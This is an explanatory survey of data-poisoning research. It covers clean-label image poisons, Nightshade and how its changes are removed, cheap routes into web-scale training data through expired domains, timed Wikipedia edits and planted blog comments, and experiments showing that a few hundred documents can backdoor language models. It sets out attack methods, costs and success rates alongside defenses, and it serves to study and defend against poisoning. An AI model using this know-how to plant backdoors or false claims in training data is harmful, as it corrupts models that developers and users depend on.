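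The attacker computes all this on one finished, clean network, but the developer's network starts from random values and changes as it trains, so the match might not hold. In the experiments it held well enough, and the average cosine for the poisoned network stayed positive throughout training. Random cropping and flipping, which developers use to get more out of their images, were a bigger obstacle and cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5% in one test. When the attackers applied the same random changes while making the poisons, success rose to 91%.

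On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes, poisoning 1% of the images worked 90% of the time against a network called ResNet-18. Feature collision worked 1% of the time under the same conditions. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images, poisoning 0.05% of them worked 80% of the time, with no pixel value changed by more than 8 steps. Making these poisons took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

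The researchers also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models by methods users can't see. The attacker's class was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs but ranked first in only one.

Since gradient matching doesn't cause collisions, filters that look for outliers in feature space did little better than guessing. Geiping and colleagues had partial success with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% this way lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20 percentage points, a loss hardly any developer would accept.

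### How well the attacks survive new conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argued in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that such success rates depend heavily on how researchers set up their tests. One of the co-authors, Tom Goldstein, had himself worked on feature collision and gradient matching.

They first reproduced the original experiments and then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision initially succeeded 92% of the time. Its success rate fell to 51% when the developer cropped and flipped the training images, and to less than 20% when the developer used a different network from the attacker's. When they mirrored the target image, the attack worked 7% of the time. Some of the supposedly clean poisons were also visibly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognizable. At a fixed poison rate of 1%, success varied with the size of the dataset,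 with no consistent pattern.

They then tested several attacks under the same rules, with 1% of the training images poisoned and no pixel value changed by more than 8 steps. Bullseye polytope, in the table below, refines the method that surrounds the target.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Final layer retrained, network known to attacker | Final layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
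| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Surrounding the target | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The objection holds for the older attacks. They are a serious threat mainly to developers who adapt a public network that the attacker can also download, though this is a common way to work.

Gradient matching held up better. In response to the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues made poisons using six networks of three different designs instead of one network. The average success rate against networks trained from scratch rose to 41%, and the rate against the design that had been most resistant rose from 8% to 35%. The average is still far below the 90% in their own tests, but an attacker may accept it if failed attempts go unnoticed.

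The mirrored target is harder to dismiss. It hardly matters to an attacker who will later upload one exact file, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to get a suitcase past a baggage scanner, which will never produce exactly the image the attacker prepared for.

A clean-label backdoor avoids this problem because the attacker can add the trigger to any picture. In the benchmark, the two backdoors of this kind succeeded less than 3% of the time against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Researchers have kept working on them. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives a trigger from a formula, so the attacker needs neither training data nor a model to design it. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) extends clean-label backdoors to the artificial pictures that developers generate to enlarge a training set. Deepfake detectors are also image classifiers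 and are open to the same kind of attack.

### Nightshade, a poison for image generators

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the best-known clean-label poison, is designed for artists who publish pictures online and don't want AI companies to train on them. Opt-out lists and notices to web crawlers work only if the companies respect them.

An image generator learns from captioned pictures. Nightshade alters a picture of a dog so that it still looks like a dog and its caption is still correct. But a generator that trains on enough of these pictures will draw a cat when someone asks for a dog.

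A model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures is easier to poison than it had seemed, because few of those pictures concern any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a popular collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions. More than 92% of the nouns each appear in less than 0.04%, or 240,000 images. The same imbalance made the vaccine articles in The Pile more effective.

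Shan and colleagues first tried plain mislabelling, with pictures of cats captioned as dogs. With 1,000 of these, the attack worked more than 90% of the time, but a filter that compares pictures with their captions caught 89% of them. Nightshade instead starts from real pictures of dogs with captions that are clearly about dogs. It has an existing generator produce typical pictures of cats, and then changes each dog picture, x, by a small amount δ:

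minimize ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖², with the visible change below a set limit

F gives the features that an image generator computes, and a is one of the generated cats. The formula keeps the first term of feature collision but replaces the pixel term with a cap on visible change. These poisons are potent because they all push the generator towards the same typical cat, whereas genuine pictures of dogs differ in pose, background and caption, so their effects partly cancel.

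With 50 poisoned images, the attack worked about 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84%. Poisoning "dog" also damaged the results for related words such as "puppy" and "husky", but not for unrelated words. The attack still worked 84% of the time after a model trained on 500 poisoned images was trained on another 200,000 clean ones. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 different concepts in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 images each, its pictures became worse overall than those of a 2017 system.

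In the tests on Stable Diffusion XL, the developer was updating a finished model with 100,000 new images, so 100 poisoned images were about 0.1% of the new data. For a smaller model trained from scratch, the attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept, and the number required grew in proportion to the clean data. If that held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, where about 624,000 images relate to dragons, spoiling "dragon" would take about 12,500 poisoned images, and spoiling "alien" would take about 1,400. A single artist is unlikely to manage 12,500, but a large group of artists could.

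### Washing the poison out

Artists took up these tools quickly. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, an earlier tool from the same team, had almost nine million downloads combined, according to the University of Cambridge. Glaze protects an artist's style against people who adapt an image generator to imitate it, usually with 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures.

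Shan and colleagues tested several ways to filter out Nightshade images. The better ones caught about half of the poisoned images but also flagged 10% of the clean ones. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean image in its test.

The earlier filters looked for odd training examples of any kind, whereas LightShed learns what Nightshade does to a picture. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on any picture, so researchers can make as many pairs of clean and poisoned images as they need. LightShed uses these pairs to train a network to ignore the content of a picture and reproduce only the added pattern. An unaltered picture should give an almost blank result. If the result contains enough information, measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern from it.

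In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined why this works. The changes that Glaze and Nightshade make are regular and follow the shapes in the picture, which helps to hide them from people but also makes them predictable for a neural network. Using both tools on one picture made the changes easier to detect, so artists who want double protection may be making things worse.

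Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade still serves its purpose if companies learn to spot the poisoned pictures and leave them out, because it then works as a "do-not-train" notice. Removing the poison is a bigger problem for artists, because a company can then train on the cleaned pictures. The LightShed researchers say they want to prompt better protection, and their project page offers the code only on request and for research use.

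Others have removed the poison without a specialized tool. One older method adds noise to a picture and then sharpens it with an upscaling model. It works best on flat, evenly colored art, because rough textures hide the poison better. According to *GLEAN* (2024), Glaze's developers objected that this and another early method degraded the pictures. That objection is getting weaker as image models improve. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can now remove protective changes.

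*Fragile by Design* (2025) tested two other protections, designed to stop people from generating pictures of a particular person, and both failed completely after cleaning. Cleaning took four to ten seconds per image. At four seconds each, a single processor would need about 76 years to clean the 600 million images in LAION-Aesthetic, so a company would probably want to detect suspicious images first and clean only those.

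*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from images to text. Its system rewrites a passage so that it still reads naturally but a language model adapted on it performs worse.

All these removal methods are good news for a developer worried about malicious images. In LightShed's tests against published tools, one trained model could recognize several kinds of change, which is encouraging. But an attacker who keeps a new method private gives the defender no examples to learn from.

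### What defenders can do now

In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) group the established defenses by when they act. Before training, developers can search the data for suspicious examples and remove them. During training, they can favor reliable examples or limit the influence of the rest. After training, they can test the model for backdoors, screen its inputs or retrain it to behave normally. These post-training methods usually need full access to the model and a small set of clean data.

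That is a reasonable demand on a company that trains its own classifier, but it is harder to meet for models that combine pictures and text. Li and colleagues note that a defender of these models can't assume which of the two an attacker has tampered with.

Image generators also lack good defenses. *Customization under Fire* (2026) looked for defenses against poisoned add-ons, the small files that people share to teach a generator a new subject or style. Many existing defenses work only on an older type of generator, and others assume knowledge that a defender wouldn't have. The best available detector caught every poisoned add-on in the test, but when the poison concerned a subject that the detector hadn't been trained on, 31% to 43% of the add-ons it flagged were harmless.

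Feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching are still the standard clean-label attacks for testing new defenses. *SAGE* (2026) tests its defense against all three. The defense cleans a training set by comparing it with already verified examples, much as DUTI did for regression. With clean-label poison, the hard part is verifying those examples, because the defender has to know where the pictures came from.

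## Getting false text into web-scale training data

In most experiments so far, researchers added poisoned data directly to their own copy of a training set. A real attacker usually can't edit a company's training set directly, but companies that train language models copy large parts of the web, where anyone can publish text.

### Pictures behind expired web addresses

The maintainers of large image collections such as LAION-400M publish a list of web links, each with a caption, rather than the pictures themselves, partly because of copyright and storage costs. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from the original sites, possibly years later. If a site's owner has stopped paying for its domain name by then, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.

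Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten popular datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. Less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, which in LAION-400M is about 40,000 pictures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so some of its domains had already expired on the day it came out, and $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures. The researchers bought several domains from each dataset, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

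The new owner of a domain can poison a model by changing only the pictures, even though the captions are fixed in the published list. In one test, on a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned apples with a single unrelated picture, to make a model trained on the data classify that picture as an apple. The attack worked for six of the ten pictures they tried, and each attempt changed only 0.00025% of the dataset.

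### Wikipedia at the moment of copying

Wikipedia offers developers regular snapshots of its content instead of letting them crawl the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if a false edit is on a page when Wikipedia copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

The software copied Wikipedia articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most English articles to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they don't expect anyone to reach these rates in practice, since Wikipedia blocks abusive users and limits rapid editing.

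### What the maintainers fixed

After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six image datasets published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each picture. The main download tool gained an option to discard pictures that no longer match their hashes. This option can discard most of a dataset's remaining pictures. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million pictures were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their originals, presumably because many sites had resized or recompressed them. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

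The reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protections are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them, which seems a good answer.

For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. On English Wikipedia, volunteers make about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia, which runs the site, has since changed its system for other reasons. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, its public task tracker, engineers dropped the mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and deprecated the older system. In the task *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, they gave guaranteed service levels as a reason for the move. A monthly schedule gives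 attackers fewer chances, but it doesn't by itself stop a well-timed edit.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the domain attack. The only match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

### From a web comment to a training set

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training set. Most of the rest comes from Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could add false text to these pages by posting comments under other people's articles and blog posts.

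Their method, HALFLIFE, splits the journey into three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a December 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced these comments, in their stored copies of the pages, with short questions and answers. They then processed the pages with the public tools that the developers of Dolma 3 had used. The first tool extracts the plain text of a page and drops menus and other clutter. After this step, 71.9% of the planted comments remained. Three filters then remove whole pages. The table applies the measured rates to a million random pages.

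| Step | Share that survives | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, so the overall probability is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

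Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The 0.13% is an upper limit, because an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach it.

These filters are designed to remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language, not to find poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, so the planted comments lowered the odds only a little. One page passed easily with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters score the page as a whole, which may also explain why survival did not significantly improve when Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get more of them through.

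### How many pages an attacker would need

If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as one experiment found, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages (250 / 0.0013). Nearly all of these attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300, or 250 / (0.719 × 0.055). Graf and colleagues consider even 190,000 attempts realistic for automated posting.

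These estimates of how many pages an attacker needs are probably too low, partly because a page with comments may not accept them from strangers. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If the same share applies to the 3.4%, the overall probability falls to 0.03% and the attacker needs about 820,000 random pages.

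To avoid harming real websites, Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comment software. They used the default settings, which allow anonymous comments. Many real sites also have spam filters and moderators.

The planted comments averaged 37.5 words on pages about something else. It is unclear whether 250 such pages would do as much as 250 documents written entirely to poison a model. Deduplication may also remove repeated comments. Graf and colleagues tested a filter that removes duplicate pages, but *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model trained on Dolma 3, reports also cutting repeated passages out of pages. An attacker could avoid that by having a language model vary the wording.

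### Text that crawlers never collect

Anyone can buy advertising space on other people's pages, which could give attackers another route into training data, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Most of the slots were empty because Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the code that fetches the advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with frames whose contents text extraction can't reach. The little text outside the frames came from the advertising networks' own software.

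A real influence operation had the same problem. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the websites of Glassbridge, a network of firms that spreads Chinese state media under other names. *Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) reports that the network's pages also use code to load their articles, and that the archived copies the researchers checked had no article text.

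Press releases on those sites don't depend on such code. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the beginning of a Chinese broadcaster's press release about a documentary, the model completed it almost word for word. Promotional text from outsiders has therefore reached the training data of at least one major model. The same test found no trace of a Russian propaganda site, although Common Crawl contains nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as evidence that a page can be in the archive without getting into a model. That can surely happen, but the test can't prove that it did here, because language models don't memorize most of what they train on.

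### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that contained one of four kinds of poison and had already passed the filters. Rewriting removed nearly all of the two crude kinds, leaving random characters in 1.2% of the pages and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. The third kind paired a trigger with harmful answers, and 70% of the answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers. The fourth kind, false claims that one company or product is better than another, survived in 65.3% of the pages.

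Rewriting web pages before training removes meaningless trigger strings more often than false claims, because a good rewrite keeps a passage's meaning. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker would need nearly three million random pages, instead of 190,000, to plant 250 documents with the trigger intact. Someone spreading a false claim would need only about 1.5 times as many pages as without rewriting.

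### What the comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues then trained language models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained such claims. The claims favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers tested the models on comparisons that weren't in the training data, measuring how often a model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored a little over 50%.

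The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that score, by poison rate in tokens. A base model has had only pretraining. Instruction tuning is a post-training step in which the model learns from example conversations, which were all clean in this experiment.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
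| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The base models clearly learned the bias. At the lowest poison rate, the effect grew with model size, probably because larger models trained on more text and therefore more poison. The 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their scores rose by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the poison rates differed tenfold. In these models, the amount of poison seems to have mattered more than its share of the training data.

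Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining bias in the largest models may be partly noise, since the researchers tested each pair with only 20 comparisons, and in the 709-million-parameter model a hundred times more poison produced a smaller shift. The table covers claims formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed all the user and assistant labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model still shifted by 18.2 points, but no shift remained after tuning.

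The attacks in these experiments would also take a much larger campaign than the one in the 250-document calculation. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate means 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 37.5 words. By HALFLIFE's estimate, an attacker would need nearly eight million random pages, or about 260,000 pages with comment sections, to place that many. The resulting bias has almost disappeared by the time the model answers users.

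The result may apply only to this kind of poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted through public web text survived several stages of clean post-training. One likely reason is that clean post-training data never contain the trigger, so the model never learns to ignore it.

### What private filters may change

HALFLIFE's percentages describe one public set of tools, but the leading AI companies use their own, and the choice of tools can make a large difference. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three common text extractors and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. The comments that get through could vary just as much.

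A company can also leave out comments. Resiliparse, the extractor that Graf and colleagues used, has a setting for whether to treat comment sections as main content, according to its *HTML2Text* documentation. Trafilatura, another popular extractor, has an option to exclude them. But the model would then lose a lot of useful discussion, such as readers' corrections and answers to technical questions.

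Secrecy also helps a company because an attacker who targets a private system has to guess, whereas Graf and colleagues' attacker can rehearse with the public tools behind Dolma 3. But outsiders can't check how well a private filter works. If it let through only a tenth as many poisoned pages as the public tools, an attacker would need about 63,000 pages with comment sections to place 250 documents, which still seems feasible for an experienced spammer. Private filters probably make the attack more expensive and less certain, but only a complete ban on comments would clearly rule it out. Developers of open models are more exposed, and so are those working in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the data.

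### Can filtering remove the poison?

Developers filtering web-scale data for poison can tolerate many false alarms. *Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after deduplication. If a poison filter wrongly removed 1% of those, losing 97 million documents would hardly matter, provided they weren't all on the same subject.

Missed poison is the bigger problem, because fluent false text looks like other text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text on a smaller dataset of the kind developers use in post-training. Each program was set to flag 2% of the examples, about the share that was poisoned. In most of the tests, the program found none of the poisoned examples.

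Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. Mass commenting would defeat a similar rule for text because it puts the same claim on many sites. Graf and colleagues propose using information about where the text came from. A developer could filter comments more strictly than the article above them, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. Graf and colleagues haven't tested these ideas, but none requires software to recognize a false claim from its wording.

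Another approach is to look for what poisoned examples have in common. Many of them must push training in the same direction to change a model's behavior, so they tend to be similar in some way. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this to captioned images. It ranks examples by several kinds of similarity and removes groups that stand out. Unlike TRIM, the defense for regression, it doesn't need an estimate of the poison rate to set how much to remove. TraceGuard suppressed a range of attacks across 19 test configurations, but it also removes good examples from clean datasets, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to avoid it.

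Some poison may have no visible pattern. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even though the text seems unrelated to it. Their poison survived 11 defenses that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that even someone who knows exactly how they made the poison can't filter it out, and they recommend that developers also examine the trained model.

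## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The figure of 250 documents in the calculations above comes from an October 2025 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor.

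The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the smallest models saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of data, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each combination, and repeated every run three times.

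Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally without the trigger but produced gibberish when a prompt contained it. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after a model has learned to follow instructions.

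### Measuring gibberish

The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th one. If a text has two tokens, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text, where the earlier words make the next one fairly easy to guess, and high for random tokens.

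The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger appended. Without the trigger, perplexity was typically between 10 and 50. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

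The figure of 250 documents has received more attention than it deserves, since it was just the smaller of the two amounts that worked. The backdoor began to appear after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and after 150 to 250 in the smallest model.

### Why a count and a percentage lead to different conclusions

Earlier experiments usually poisoned a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1% of the tokens. The table shows how many 1,680-token documents that would take at each size, and how small a share of the data 250 documents make up.

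| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, the largest model takes about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest, and developers become safer by collecting more data. An attacker would need six million documents to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the extra data offers no protection and may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to pick up any given poisoned page.

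The main runs can't fully separate these possibilities, because model size and the amount of data grew together. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which could happen to cancel out the dilution. The runs with half and twice the usual data are more informative because they compare models of the same size. In those runs, four times as much clean text made no consistent difference to how many poisoned documents the model had to be trained on.

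If a trigger never appears in clean text, that text can't contradict the poisoned examples built around it. But many genuine pages contradict false claims about vaccines, so an attacker spreading such a claim may well need more poisoned documents when there is more clean text on the subject.

### How constant the number is

Souly and colleagues also continued pretraining a half-trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, adding poisoned examples that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success much better than the rate did.

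The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on how they were arranged. A training program adjusts the parameters once per batch of examples, and the attack needed more poison when a larger part of each batch was poisoned. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. When they filled entire batches with poison, about four batches were enough, whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. So the number needed stays nearly constant as clean data grows, but it can change a lot with how the poison is distributed across batches.

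The same was true in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

S is the attack success rate, n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but the number of poisoned examples needed clearly depends only weakly on dataset size.

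The learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model, had a much bigger effect. In a similar test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the learning rate to one-sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Planting more complex behavior also takes more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) in 161 fine-tuning runs. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the dataset. Runs often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the dataset, but the attack needed many more of them than in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

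### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 lists from the model without the German instruction, written for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the chosen name, and never otherwise.

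This experiment relies on subliminal learning, the effect behind *Phantom Transfer*. But the researchers also found the same pattern without it, in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. When other digits had the patch, the network misread 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images without the patch raised that share to 60.5%.

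Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so a language model can't learn from these lists alone which one goes with German. It tends to link German to the task, and the effect therefore doesn't appear when someone asks for a short story. The clean lists have the same task but no German, so after training on both, only the name can explain the German.

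The effect occurred only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones and there was a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a dataset of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

These results go further than Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data does little to weaken an attack. They also mean that a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone could miss the poisoning, since that model may behave normally.

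### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied model size separately. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples each. They poisoned up to 2% of each dataset, or 100 examples. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests and another to be biased against a politician. A third planted a backdoor that made the models insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave a certain year.

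The researchers scored each behavior from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. If the analysis used natural logarithms, as its charts suggest, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an additional rise of about 0.15 for harmful answers, 0.09 for bias and 0.06 for the backdoor. After five passes through the data, the first two trends were statistically significant, but the backdoor trend was not (p = 0.13), even though backdoors are the closest match to the October 2025 experiment.

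One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend for harmful answers and bias. Without it, the backdoor trend also becomes significant, but leaving out a family because its results don't fit is a weak basis for a conclusion. Bowen and colleagues call the overall backdoor result suggestive but inconclusive. They also point out that poison rates on the open web could be orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest rate they tested.

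The two studies are reasonably compatible. Bowen and colleagues kept the dataset the same size and found that larger models tend to learn more from it. Souly and colleagues enlarged the dataset along with the model and found that the attack stayed about equally effective. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also reports that attack success rose with model size. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, however, the larger models lost more of their planted bias during later training, so size can make poison easier to learn without making it last.

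### A theory with two answers

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's ordinary writing. They don't measure whether a backdoor works. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, compared with a model that trained on no poison. In the language models they trained, it roughly followed a power law:

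Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poison rate, C is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls.

In a simple theory, the exponent a would be 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at the bottom of its loss curve, where the slope is zero, so the damage grows with the square of that movement, or ε². In real models, though, the exponent was usually not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

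To explain this, Halder and colleagues analyze a simplified learner whose data include rare, extreme but informative examples. The chance that an example is larger than t is t^(−q), so extreme examples are more common when q is small. The learner caps the influence of every example at a level τ. A low cap throws away information from the extreme examples, while a high cap lets poison do more damage. The best cap balances these two errors, and the result depends on how much data there is:

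- When data is scarce compared with the number of parameters, the damage is about Kτ^(−q) + Mετ², with K and M constant. The best cap makes it proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).
- When data is plentiful, the damage is about (Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)², with A and B constant. The best cap makes it proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the poison rate 100-fold would then reduce the damage only 10-fold when data is scarce, but 100-fold when it is plentiful. In the simple theory, where the exponent is 2, the damage would fall 10,000-fold.

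The difference arises because some parameters depend on only a few clean examples when data is scarce, and one poisoned example can outweigh them. With plentiful data, every parameter has many clean examples to dilute the poison. A backdoor trigger is arguably an extreme case of scarcity, since no clean example contains it. That would fit the finding that more clean text doesn't help, but it is an analogy that the theory doesn't prove.

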